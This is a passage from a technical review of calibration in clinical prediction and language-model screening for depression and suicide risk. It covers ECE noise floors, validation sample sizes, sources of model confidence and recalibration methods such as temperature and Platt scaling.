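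Net benefit barely changed, although the ECE fell by four-fifths. Only about 11% of the women who newly crossed the threshold had a malignant tumour, so the benefit of finding more cancers and the harm of more false alarms almost cancelled out. A large ECE can therefore be harmless at a given threshold, and a model with a small ECE can still be miscalibrated at the threshold the clinic uses.

### Bins and the noise floor

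The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If a bin is too wide, errors in opposite directions cancel within it. Suppose a bin holds 50 people with a stated risk of 5% and a true risk of 15%, and 50 people with a stated risk of 15% and a true risk of 5%. The stated and true risks both average 10%, so the expected frequency matches the average stated risk even though every prediction is off by 10 percentage points. Merging bins can lower the ECE but never raise it. Putting all 200 people from the first example in one bin lowers the ECE from 0.07 to 0.04.

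If the bins are too narrow, each holds few patients, and the ECE counts chance variation as miscalibration. *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* (Weber, Weber and Lopez Alcaraz, 2025) used a DAIC-WOZ split with 35 people in its validation portion. A perfectly calibrated model that labels 35 people with 75% confidence each would get 26.25 labels right on average, but in any one sample it might get 24 or 29. Its ECE would therefore average about 0.06, even though its true calibration error is zero.

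If the researchers split the same 35 people into five bins of seven, the expected ECE rises to 0.13 and the expected maximum calibration error is 0.25. Accuracy in a bin of seven can't be exactly 75%, because the nearest possible results are five right (71%) and six right (86%). With one person per bin, the expected ECE reaches 0.375.

This minimum is the noise floor, the average ECE of a model with perfect probabilities. In a bin of n people whose true probability is p, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Halving the floor therefore takes four times as many people. For a perfectly calibrated model with 75% confidence throughout, the floor is:

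| People tested | One bin | Five equal bins | Ten equal bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.06 | 0.13 | – |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 3,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A perfectly calibrated model tested on 100 people, with five bins, gets an ECE of 0.08 on average, though the same score would be poor on 3,000 people. Because this average depends on the number of people and bins, readers can't use ECE to rank models from papers that differ in either.

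Small test sets also favor uninformative models. Suppose 50 people have true risks of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 75%, ten people at each level, for an average of 30%. A model that predicts every risk correctly fills five bins and has an expected ECE of 0.09. A model that gives everyone 30% puts them all in one bin, has an expected ECE of about 0.04, and would usually score better even though it can't identify who is at higher risk.

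### Intervals and corrected estimates

Researchers often use the bootstrap to show how uncertain a calibration measure is. They draw a new sample of the same size from their test set, with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. They recompute the measure on that sample, repeat both steps perhaps 1,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

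Bootstrapping works well for the AUC but badly for a low ECE. For the recalibrated ADNEX model, the ECE was 0.017, but its bootstrap interval ran from 0.019 to 0.050, which excludes the estimate. Each bootstrap sample adds noise to the noise already in the data, and because the ECE ignores whether predictions are too high or too low, extra noise mostly pushes it up. For a perfectly calibrated model, the average bootstrap ECE is about 1.4 times the noise floor.

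Comparing the ECE with its floor is more informative. A researcher can keep the model's stated risks and simulate outcomes from them, so that a person at 20% becomes a case in about one run out of five. Repeating this many times shows what ECE to expect if every stated risk were right. For the 200 people in the first example, the simulated ECE would average 0.04, with a standard deviation of about 0.015. The observed 0.07 is two standard deviations higher, so the classifier is probably miscalibrated, but chance alone would produce an average ECE more than half as large.

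A debiased estimator subtracts the noise directly, which is easiest with squared gaps, as in the miscalibration part of the Brier score. If a bin of n people has an observed frequency of f, chance inflates its squared gap by about f(1 − f)/(n − 1). Subtracting this from every bin in the example lowers the miscalibration from 0.0102 to 0.0054. For a well-calibrated model, whose true miscalibration is near zero, an estimate that is right on average will sometimes be negative.

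Other estimators avoid bins by fitting a smooth curve of outcomes against stated risks. The integrated calibration index (ICI) is the average distance between that curve and the diagonal across everyone in the dataset, and the estimated calibration index (ECI) uses squared distances. For ADNEX, the ICI was 0.094 before recalibration and 0.014 afterwards, close to the ECE both times. A smooth curve removes the arbitrary bin edges, but the researcher still has to choose how smooth to make it. Van Calster and colleagues also note that even a perfect model usually gets an ICI slightly above zero.

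They recommend the smoothed plot, with a confidence band, over any of these summaries, because a single number doesn't show where the errors are or whether the probabilities are too high or too low. They consider the ECE, ICI, slope and intercept acceptable additions to the plot.

### How many patients a validation study needs

With too few patients, a calibration plot can make a perfectly calibrated model look badly calibrated. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 validation studies of a model that predicts which adults in hospital with covid-19 will get worse. Each study had 100 patients, about 43 of whom got worse, and the researchers generated the outcomes so that the model's probabilities were exactly right. The calibration curves still varied widely between studies. Among patients with a stated risk below 5%, the observed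 risk ranged from about 0% to 30%. At a stated risk of 90%, it ranged from about 60% to 100%.

The traditional rule of thumb is to include at least 100 people with the condition and 100 without it, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. The number of people a study must recruit to meet it depends on the prevalence. At the 30% prevalence in DAIC-WOZ, a study needs about 330 people to get 100 cases. At 10% it needs 1,000, and at 0.7%, the average suicide rate in Spittal and colleagues' review, it needs about 14,000.

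Even 100 cases leave a lot of uncertainty about calibration. *External validation of clinical prediction models* reports 1,000 simulated studies of a well-calibrated model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis. With about 100 cases among 461 people, the 95% confidence interval was on average 0.09 wide for the AUC but 0.46 wide for the calibration slope, so a typical study could not have distinguished a slope of 1 from 0.8. With 200 cases, the interval for the slope was still 0.33 wide.

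Riley and colleagues recommend that researchers calculate the sample size for their particular model instead of using the rule of thumb. The researcher enters the expected prevalence, the AUC, the distribution of stated risks and the required precision into free software (pmvalsampsize, for Stata and R), which calculates a sample size for each measure. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021) gives simpler formulas, which assume that the model's logits are normally distributed.

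For the covid-19 model, with an AUC of 0.77 and 43% of patients deteriorating, the calculation gave these minimum sizes:

| What the study estimates | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| AUC, interval 0.1 wide | 347 |
| Net benefit at a 30% threshold | 407 |
| Observed / expected cases | 423 |
| Calibration slope, interval 0.3 wide | 949 |

Estimating the calibration slope precisely takes by far the most patients. With 949 patients, 408 of whom deteriorated, simulated calibration curves differed by 5 to 15 percentage points over most of the range. With 233 patients, enough to provide the 100 cases in the rule of thumb, they differed by 20 to 25 points. Narrowing the slope's confidence interval to a width of 0.2 would take 2,137 patients and reduce the variation between curves only a little, so Riley and colleagues regard 949 as a sensible target.

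Depression benchmarks fall far short of this. The test portion of DAIC-WOZ has 47 people, 14 of them positive. The interval for a slope shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so if the thrombosis simulations apply here, 14 cases would give an interval about 1.3 wide. That is too wide to distinguish a well-calibrated model from one that doubles every logit. Even the full DAIC-WOZ dataset has fewer than 100 cases (Lin counts 57 positives among 189 people, and Weber and colleagues count 56), and most of those people are in the training portion. The 2025 eRisk test set, with 102 positives among 909 users, just meets the lower rule of thumb.

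### How mental-health papers report calibration

Weber and colleagues are among the few who report calibration on DAIC-WOZ. They combined a speech model, the language model BERT and a set of acoustic and text features, and got an AUC of 0.88 on the 47 test interviews. They also drew a calibration curve and a decision curve, and concluded from a calibration error of 0.04 that the model is well calibrated and "can be trusted".

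The reported ECE can't support that conclusion. In the 50-person example above, a perfectly calibrated model had an expected ECE of 0.09 with five bins, and the model that gave everyone 30% had an expected ECE of 0.04. Weber and colleagues report neither an interval nor the number of bins, so readers can't work out what ECE to expect from a perfectly calibrated model on their test set. They also describe their model as particularly reliable at high probabilities, but its precision and recall imply that it labelled only 11 people as depressed, eight of them correctly. It found every depressed man in the test set but only 14% of the depressed women, which suggests it understated women's risk. A calibration curve for men and women combined would not show this.

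A paper on video blogs relies on visual agreement. Hua, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *ASYM*, built a depression classifier that uses voice and facial movements and had an AUC of about 0.79 on two datasets. They sorted the predictions for their validation videos, 96 in one dataset and 182 in the other, into ten bins of equal width. They report "excellent consistency across all bins" and no systematic bias, but no ECE. They do give four pairs of numbers:

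| Dataset and range | Average stated probability | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| D-Vlog, above 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| D-Vlog, 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| LMVD, above 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| LMVD, 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

The stated probability is too high in all four. This is consistent with a bias but doesn't prove one, since four independent gaps would all point the same way by chance one time in eight. With 96 videos in ten bins, each bin has fewer than ten videos on average. In a bin of ten videos with a true frequency of 50%, chance alone moves the observed frequency by about 13 points. The data are too sparse to show excellent calibration or to rule it out.

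Revathy, Karthiga and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCon-AutismNet*, describe a real counterpart to the model that calls everyone "not depressed". Their autism-screening system combines brain recordings with a dialogue model based on GPT-2, and was trained and tested on synthetic data. Its ECE was 0.04 (bootstrap interval 0.031 to 0.051), but its AUC was 0.503, so it ranked cases no better than chance. Revathy and colleagues say that the system can't yet support any screening claim and that its ECE isn't evidence of useful discrimination. They explain that noise added during training to protect privacy pushed the probabilities towards 50%, which makes a low ECE easy to get when about half the examples are positive.

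They also report a Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which checks whether the binned frequencies depart from the diagonal by more than chance would explain. The result was not significant (p = 0.45), which they interpret as agreement with perfect calibration. Van Calster and colleagues call the test outdated. It misses serious miscalibration in small samples and flags trivial errors in very large ones, and its p-value doesn't measure the size or direction of the problem.

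### What the reporting guidelines ask for

TRIPOD+AI, one of two reporting checklists that apply here, covers clinical prediction models of every kind, from regression to deep learning. The glossary in *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) defines model evaluation as estimating discrimination, calibration and clinical utility, and recommends assessing calibration with a smooth curve on a plot. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the published version of Van Calster and colleagues' guidance, gives similar advice. It calls four things essential: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the stated probabilities for people with and without the condition.

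*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extends TRIPOD+AI to language models and has 19 main items and 50 subitems. Several are relevant to a screening classifier. Authors should state whether the model outputs a probability, a label or free text and, for classification, how they obtained any probabilities and chose any thresholds. Studies that evaluate a model on patient data should also report the number of participants and outcome events in each analysis. Readers can estimate the noise floor from these counts.

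No item in the TRIPOD-LLM checklist mentions calibration. Authors have to report performance on metrics they specified in advance, but the item on suitable metrics covers generated text, such as summaries and answers to questions, and not classification. Authors also have to report their sample size but don't have to justify it. Riley and colleagues note that the original TRIPOD guideline covered both calibration and the reason for the study size. A study could therefore test a depression classifier on 47 interviews, report only its F1 score and still complete the TRIPOD-LLM checklist. Authors who want to show that their probabilities are usable need to follow TRIPOD+AI as well. Gallifant and colleagues plan to review the TRIPOD-LLM checklist every three months, so the missing items would be easy to add.

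## Where does a language model's confidence come from, and how good is it unadjusted?

A calibration check needs a probability for each person, and researchers can get one from a language model in three ways. They can read the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, ask it to write a probability, or run it repeatedly and count how often it gives each answer. The three methods can give widely different results for the same person.

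### Reading the token probabilities

Rescaling the probabilities of the allowed answers to add up to 100%, as in the earlier yes-or-no example, also works with more than two labels.

Kallstenius, Duvernoy and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, did this with nine labels. Their 60,889 posts from Reddit and Twitter covered depression, anxiety, suicidal ideation, five other conditions and a normal baseline, and the labels came from the forum or from what the writers said about themselves. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to name the category, read the probability of the first token of each label name, and rescaled the nine numbers. This works only if no two labels begin with the same token, as was the case here. For an invented post, the calculation might look like this:

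| First token of | Model's probability | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 40% | 50% |
| Suicidal ideation | 24% | 30% |
| The other seven labels | 16% | 20% |
| Anything else | 20% | – |

The model would label this post "depression" with 50% confidence, but it also gives a 30% probability of suicidal ideation. A service that reviews every post above 10% for suicidal ideation would still review it. Kallstenius and colleagues scored each model only on its top label. By that measure, the unmodified GPT-4o-mini missed 650 of the 2,000 test posts labelled as suicidal ideation. It may have ranked suicidal ideation second for some of those posts, with a substantial probability. If so, a low probability threshold would catch them, but it would also produce more false alarms.

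Rescaling hides how much probability the model put on words other than the labels. A label with 24% out of a total of 80% ends up at 30%, and so does a label with 0.3% out of a total of 1%. In the second case, 99% of the probability was on other words, so the 30% may mean very little. Developers can spot this by recording the total before they rescale.

The answer format matters too. Kallstenius and colleagues had fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-4o-mini to write label names, but in the first version of their paper they tested it by asking for a letter code, and its accuracy was 74.5%. When they asked the same model for label names, its accuracy rose to 88.6%. They don't report an ECE or Brier score for the language model in the main paper, but a format that changes the top label this often must also change the label probabilities.

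One of their results suggests that the token probabilities added little to the label. They combined the fine-tuned model with a conventional text classifier in two ways, one using all nine of the language model's probabilities and the other using only its top label. The combinations were 93.9% and 93.8% accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. This could happen if most of the probabilities were so close to 0% or 100% that they contained little information beyond the label.

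### Asking for a number

A model can also write its probability as part of the answer. This is often called verbalized confidence, and it works even if the developer doesn't give users token probabilities. Lee and colleagues, for example, asked GPT-4 to predict, yes or no, whether a patient would report suicidal thoughts with a plan, and then to rate its confidence as high, medium or low.

That rating describes the model's confidence in its answer, not the patient's risk, so a "no" with low confidence probably means a higher risk than a "no" with high confidence. "Low" also has no fixed numerical meaning, so a clinic would have to check how many patients in each category actually had a plan. Asking the model directly for the patient's risk avoids both problems, but the answer can still be badly calibrated.

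Language models tend to give high, round numbers when asked how confident they are. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025), nine models rated their confidence in their answers to medical exam questions from 0 to 100. Every model's typical rating was between 90 and 100, even for models that got four in ten questions wrong, and most ratings were multiples of five.

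A model's stated confidence can also change with wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave five open models an answer to a trivia question and had them write only the probability that it was correct. When they replaced one correct form of an answer with the dataset's standard form, the average rating rose by 11 percentage points. The standard correct answer averaged only 6 points higher than a plausible wrong one, and it was rated lower in 22% of pairs. If screening models behave similarly, two patients who describe the same symptoms in different words could get noticeably different risk estimates.

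### Counting repeated answers

Researchers can also run the same prompt many times and use the share of "yes" answers as the probability. If the model answers in one word, without reasoning first, that share is just a noisy estimate of its token probability. A model that assigns 15% to "yes" will output "yes" in about 15 of every 100 runs.

Ten runs are too few for a service with a low threshold. If a clinic refers anyone who gets at least one "yes" in ten, it will refer 40% of the people the model puts at 5% risk and miss 20% of those it puts at 15%. Estimating a 10% risk with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 900 runs per person.

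Sampling is more informative when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Once the model has written three paragraphs arguing that a patient is depressed, it will almost certainly answer "yes", so the token probability mainly reflects the argument it happened to write. Another run on the same interview might produce a different argument and a different answer, and counting the answers from many runs captures this variation.

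The share of "yes" answers also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so in principle every run gives the same answer, whatever the underlying probability. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the model's logits before it chooses, which raises a 70% probability of "yes" to 84%. The confidence therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of temperature.

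More runs reduce the noise, but they can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. A model that has learned to treat exhaustion as a sign of depression might flag the tired parent of a newborn in 20 runs out of 20. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option in each of 500 medical exam questions with "insufficient information". GPT-4o assigned an average probability of 88% to the option it chose, but only 38% of its choices were right. Repeated draws from those probabilities would mostly have given the same wrong answers.

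Even two very different models make many of the same mistakes. In Kallstenius and colleagues' study, the conventional classifier and the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini both misclassified 3.8% of posts, compared with the 0.9% expected if their errors were independent. Repeated runs of one model have far more in common than those two models, so 20 matching answers from one model are much weaker evidence than matching answers from 20 independent sources.

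### Why the numbers tend to be too high

Overconfidence comes partly from how developers train models. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict text by minimising log loss, which is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. If "yes" is the next word in 70% of similar passages, the model minimises its loss by giving "yes" a probability of 70%.

Developers then train the model on human preferences, rewarding responses that people, or a model trained to imitate them, rate highly. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and "yes" is correct 70% of the time. A model that says "yes" with probability q earns, on average:

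0.7 × q + 0.3 × (1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This is highest when q is 100%, so the reward pushes the model to answer "yes" every time, although "yes" is wrong in 30% of cases. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from its pre-trained version, which limits the effect.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reports that pre-trained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that later training worsens calibration even when it improves accuracy. Its evidence includes OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. The paper adds that most benchmarks score both "I don't know" and a wrong answer as zero, so a model scores best by always guessing.

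Models also tend to favour their own answers. In Kim and Kang's trivia experiment, models rated their own wrong answers 4 percentage points higher than another model's wrong answers to the same questions, and about as high as the correct answers. The prompt didn't identify who had written each answer, so the models may simply have rated familiar answers higher.

Two 2026 studies looked inside models to find where their reported confidence comes from. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 27B forms a confidence signal as it finishes its answer, before it has to report one. When they copied this signal from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the reported confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The signal also contained information that the token probabilities didn't, so the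 reported confidence is more than a rough copy of them.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) studied inflated confidence in two 3-billion-parameter models. It focused on cases where a model was confident in a wrong answer and less confident when the correct answer replaced it. A small set of components in the middle and later layers caused most of the inflation. Removing under 1% of a model's internal connections eliminated about three-quarters of the inflation. Adjusting ten components lowered the ECE on a trivia dataset from 0.49 to 0.11 in one model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the other.

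For the second model, the setting with the lowest ECE had a worse Brier score than a gentler adjustment (0.161 against 0.146), so that setting probably made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. Both studies used general-knowledge and exam questions, where every answer is right or wrong, so the same components may not control how a model estimates a patient's risk.

### Tests on medical questions

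Bentegeac and colleagues compared token probabilities with written confidence on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam, using models from 2024 and earlier. They scored each by its AUC, which here measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, rather than ill patients from healthy ones.

| Model | AUC, written confidence | AUC, token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
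| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The token probability was better for all nine models. For the weakest ones, the written confidence was barely better than chance.

The Brier scores were much closer for the best model, GPT-4o, at 0.09 for its token probabilities and 0.10 for its written confidence. GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly, and its written confidence scored no better than writing "89%" beside every answer, which would also have scored 0.10. Its token probabilities ranked the answers well but were clustered near 100%. The threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones rounded to 100%, and 66% of the answers below it were still correct.

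Small models did far worse. Phi-3-Mini's written confidence had a Brier score of 0.42, close to the 0.44 it would have got by stating 100% confidence every time. The worst score for token probabilities was Gemma 2 9B's 0.35, compared with the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% for every answer. Bentegeac and colleagues used the raw probability of the chosen letter. Rescaling can only raise that number, so it would have made these overconfident models look slightly more overconfident.

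Tahermazandarani and colleagues found that newer models can do much better on ordinary exam questions. The table gives the written-confidence results for four of the five models they tested, before and after the correct option was removed. After the removal, "insufficient information" counted as the right answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Accuracy, option removed | Average confidence, option removed | ECE, option removed |
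|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 0.04 | 19% | 69% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 0.12 | 38% | 86% | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 91% | 0.17 | 16% | 97% | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | 0.49 | 24% | over 99% | 0.76 |

With 500 questions and ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would typically get an ECE of 0.03 to 0.05, and GPT-5's 0.04 on the normal questions is within that range. When the answer choices didn't include the correct option, GPT-5 chose "insufficient information" only 19% of the time, and its ECE rose to 0.60.

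The danger is somewhat smaller than that figure suggests. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer with more than 80% confidence on 19% of the altered questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o had the lower ECE. GPT-5's ECE is larger than the 0.50 gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, so it must have been underconfident in some bins. It may have correctly chosen "insufficient information" and then given a low number that reflected uncertainty about the medical answer.

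The altered questions kept all the clinical facts and lacked only the correct option. A model might respond differently to a screening interview in which the patient hardly mentions their mood, because the facts are missing. But the experiment shows that good calibration on complete questions can disappear when the correct answer isn't among the choices. A classifier limited to "depressed" and "not depressed" has no option for a transcript with too little information to judge.

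Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to the intact questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. The models' confidence hardly changed, which the researchers count as a failure to recognise uncertainty. But the warnings removed no information and accuracy stayed roughly the same, so a calibrated model's confidence should also have stayed about the same.

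### The same answer under a different prompt

Studies disagree about whether token probabilities or written confidence scores are better calibrated. Kim and Kang found that changing the prompt can reverse which looks better. They kept five open models' answers to general-knowledge questions and the written confidence scores fixed, then measured the token probability of each answer after different prompts. For answers of several tokens, they used the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

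The same answers had an average token probability of 15% after the bare question and 73% after the prompt that had produced them, which asked for a "best guess" and a probability. The models were mostly underconfident with the bare question and overconfident with the longer prompt. The ranking of the answers also changed, and the AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.57 to 0.76. The models' written confidence had an AUC of 0.70, between the two.

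Most of the change came from the instructions, especially the request for a short answer. A chat model given only a question may be likely to start a full sentence, which would make the correct one-word answer improbable even if the full sentence would contain it.

Screening prompts usually list the allowed labels, which should reduce the problem. When Kim and Kang gave the models multiple-choice options, changing the prompt shifted the ECE comparison by at most 0.06 for four of the five models. For Qwen3.5 9B, released in 2026, the shift was still 0.15 on one dataset and 0.34 on the other. Developers therefore need to measure calibration and fit any correction with the exact prompt the clinic will use, and redo both if the wording changes. Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted under one prompt did not carry over to another.

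### Evidence from suicide and depression screening

The most favourable report in mental health concerns suicide risk after a hospital stay. McCoy and Perlis (2025) write in *Reasoning language models for more transparent prediction of suicide risk* that, in their earlier study, GPT-4o produced "well-calibrated predictions of suicide risk" from discharge notes without any training on the task. The newer study used the same group of patients, from two Massachusetts hospitals, to test models small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

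McCoy and Perlis listed risk and protective factors in the prompt and asked for the patient's "hazard" of death by suicide within 12 months, as a number between 0 and 1. Their main model was a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to write out its reasoning. It had a c-statistic (the equivalent of an AUC for outcomes over time) of 0.64, the same as the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B and slightly below GPT-4o's 0.67. They conclude that neither their model nor GPT-4o ranks patients well enough for clinical use.

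These results don't show that the written hazards were calibrated. The methods section lists a calibration index for the survival models, but the results don't report its value. A survival model converts the written hazard into a predicted risk using coefficients fitted to these patients' outcomes, so its predictions could be well calibrated even if the language model's own numbers were far too high.

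Because of how the patients were chosen, the same probabilities also cannot be well calibrated for both the study sample and the hospitals' patients as a whole. The researchers matched each of 1,995 people who had died by suicide or accident with five who had not died by suicide, so about 17% of the sample were cases. Among all 458,053 adults from whom they drew the sample, the share was 0.4%. A model that was right on average in the sample would overstate the risk almost 40-fold across the hospitals' patients. If the matched patients were typical of the rest, a risk of 40% in the sample would correspond to roughly 1.4% in the hospitals.

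The results also suggest that the written hazards varied too much between patients. The hazard ratio was 4.65, apparently for a rating of 1 compared with a rating of 0. If the relationship is the same along the whole scale, a patient rated 0.8 would die by suicide or accident at about three times the rate of one rated 0.1, whereas the ratings read as probabilities imply eight times the risk. The comparison is approximate because the model estimated suicide within a year, while the study counted suicides and accidental deaths over an average of about five years.

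The prompt may also have affected the estimates. Its example of the required format used a hazard of 0.4, about 90 times the share of patients who died by suicide or accident during the whole study. McCoy and Perlis did not test other prompts, so it's unclear whether the example raised the estimates.

Other studies found errors in both directions. *Evaluating of BERT-based and Large Language Mod for Suicide Detection*, a systematic review, describes experiments in which models and mental health professionals rated the same written case descriptions. GPT-3.5 rated suicide risk lower than about 95% of the professionals did. GPT-4 matched their average rating for the risk of a suicide attempt but rated suicidal thoughts about half a standard deviation higher. In another study in the review, GPT-3.5 caught every suicidal post in a social-media dataset, but only 57% of the posts it flagged were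 labelled suicidal. These studies compare models with professional opinion or existing labels, not with what later happened to patients, but they show that the same model can seem to underestimate risk on one kind of text and overestimate it on another.

Depression and suicide classifiers can also be underconfident. The probabilities from the smartphone-screenshot model described earlier were not nearly extreme enough. A clinic can't assume that lowering every extreme probability will help until it has checked which way its own classifier errs.

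These suicide-risk studies used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and small Llama models, all released before 2026, so they don't show how well calibrated current models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked developers' technical reports and model cards for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Clinics may also have fewer ways to get a probability from newer models. Tahermazandarani and colleagues couldn't obtain token probabilities from GPT-5 through OpenAI's interface. A clinic with the same restriction would have to ask the model to state a probability or pay for repeated runs.

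## Can the probabilities be corrected afterwards?

Recalibration can often correct a model's probabilities. A researcher uses a calibration set, the labelled cases held back from training, to fit a function that converts each stated probability into a better-calibrated one. Fitting the function requires only the stated probabilities and the outcomes, so recalibration also works for models whose weights are private.

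### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, T:

corrected probability = σ(logit(p) / T)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns a logit back into a probability. Suppose a model outputs a risk of 97%. The odds are 97 to 3, or 32.3, and the logit is 3.48. Dividing by T = 2 gives a logit of 1.74, which is a probability of 85%. Similarly, 3% becomes 15%. Setting T = 2 fully corrects a model whose logits are all twice what they should be.

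A researcher fits T by finding the value that gives the lowest log loss on the calibration set. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the loss has a single minimum if the model mislabels at least one case in the set, which makes the search easy. If the model labels every case correctly, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and every probability is pushed to 0% or 100%. This can happen by luck in a small set, since a model that is 90% accurate will label 20 cases without an error about 12% of the time. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding values of T below 1, which prevents the problem but also makes it impossible to correct an underconfident model.

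They trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made it popular for neural networks and reported that the simplest method was often the most effective. Saidi and Almulla's R-GCRED combines it with retrieval.

With two labels, temperature scaling can't change a probability of 50%, because it divides the logit by a temperature T, and the logit of 50% is zero. It also can't move anyone's probability across 50%. If a model overstates everyone's risk, a T above 1 lowers the risks above 50% but raises those below it.

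In the earlier example of 200 people, this makes the overall bias worse. Their stated risks added up to 43 expected cases, but only 35 people were depressed. The best-fitting T, 1.2, lowers the top risk from 90% to 86% and raises the 20% risk to 24%, although only 16% of the people in that group were depressed. The expected number of cases rises to 48.

### Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration

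Three other methods can correct an overall bias. This table shows the result of fitting each method to the same 200 people:

| Stated risk | People | Observed frequency | Temperature | Platt | Beta | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 20% | 50 | 16% | 24% | 17% | 17% | 16% |
| 40% | 25 | 28% | 42% | 27% | 27% | 28% |
| 60% | 15 | 40% | 58% | 37% | 37% | 40% |
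| 90% | 10 | 60% | 86% | 62% | 61% | 60% |

Platt scaling fits a slope and an intercept by logistic regression:

corrected probability = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

In the example, a is 0.58 and b is −0.77, so a stated risk of 50% becomes 32%. The fitted slope, a, is what researchers report as the calibration slope, so estimating it takes as many patients for a correction as for a validation study. In the thrombosis simulations described earlier, the interval around the slope was 0.46 wide with about 100 cases. A clinic that recalibrates a well-calibrated model on 100 cases could easily fit a slope of 0.8 or 1.2 and make the probabilities slightly worse.

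Some software applies the formula to the probability itself, as σ(a × p + b). *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) points out that the scikit-learn library does this. No choice of a and b leaves every probability unchanged, so this version alters even a well-calibrated model's probabilities. With a = 4 and b = −2, for example, 50% stays at 50%, but 0% becomes 12% and 100% becomes 88%.

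Isotonic regression finds the corrected probabilities with the lowest Brier score on the calibration set, without assuming a formula, requiring only that they never fall as the stated risk rises. The observed frequencies in the table already rise from row to row, so the method uses them as the corrected probabilities. If only three of the 25 people at 40% had been depressed, their frequency of 12% would be below the 16% in the row above, so the method would merge the two rows and give all 75 people a probability of 15%.

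Isotonic regression can correct any error that preserves the order of the risks, but it overfits more easily than Platt scaling, according to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025). The 60% in the bottom row comes from ten people. If a group contains no cases, isotonic regression assigns everyone in it a risk of 0%, and a single later case in that group makes the log loss infinite.

Beta calibration fits three numbers, again by minimising log loss:

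corrected probability = σ(a × ln(p) − b × ln(1 − p) + c)

If a equals b, beta calibration is the same as Platt scaling, and if c is also zero, it is the same as temperature scaling. If a and b differ, it can correct high and low risks by different amounts. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, a predicted 90% falls to 74%, while 10% barely changes. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, stresses that beta calibration can also leave good probabilities unchanged. Its main criticism is that three parameters may be too few to correct a badly distorted model.

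Large comparisons slightly favour methods that fit only a few parameters. Berta and colleagues ran nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. In their two-class tests, the best methods were Platt scaling on logits, beta calibration, and a variant of Platt scaling with a squared term. But in the largest set, 832 experiments with conventional classifiers, no method consistently beat leaving the probabilities uncorrected.

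*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) also used tabular data and tested 21 kinds of classifier. Beta calibration lowered the log loss in 67% of cases and Platt scaling in 50%, while isotonic regression raised it slightly on average. The experiment's design caused some of the harm, because setting aside a calibration set left each model with less training data. Neither study included language models.

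### What recalibration can't change

Temperature scaling and beta calibration do not change the AUC, because they apply an increasing function to the stated risks and so keep people in the same order. Platt scaling also leaves the AUC unchanged unless the fitted slope is negative. Isotonic regression can create ties, as in the merged rows above, and these can shift the AUC slightly.

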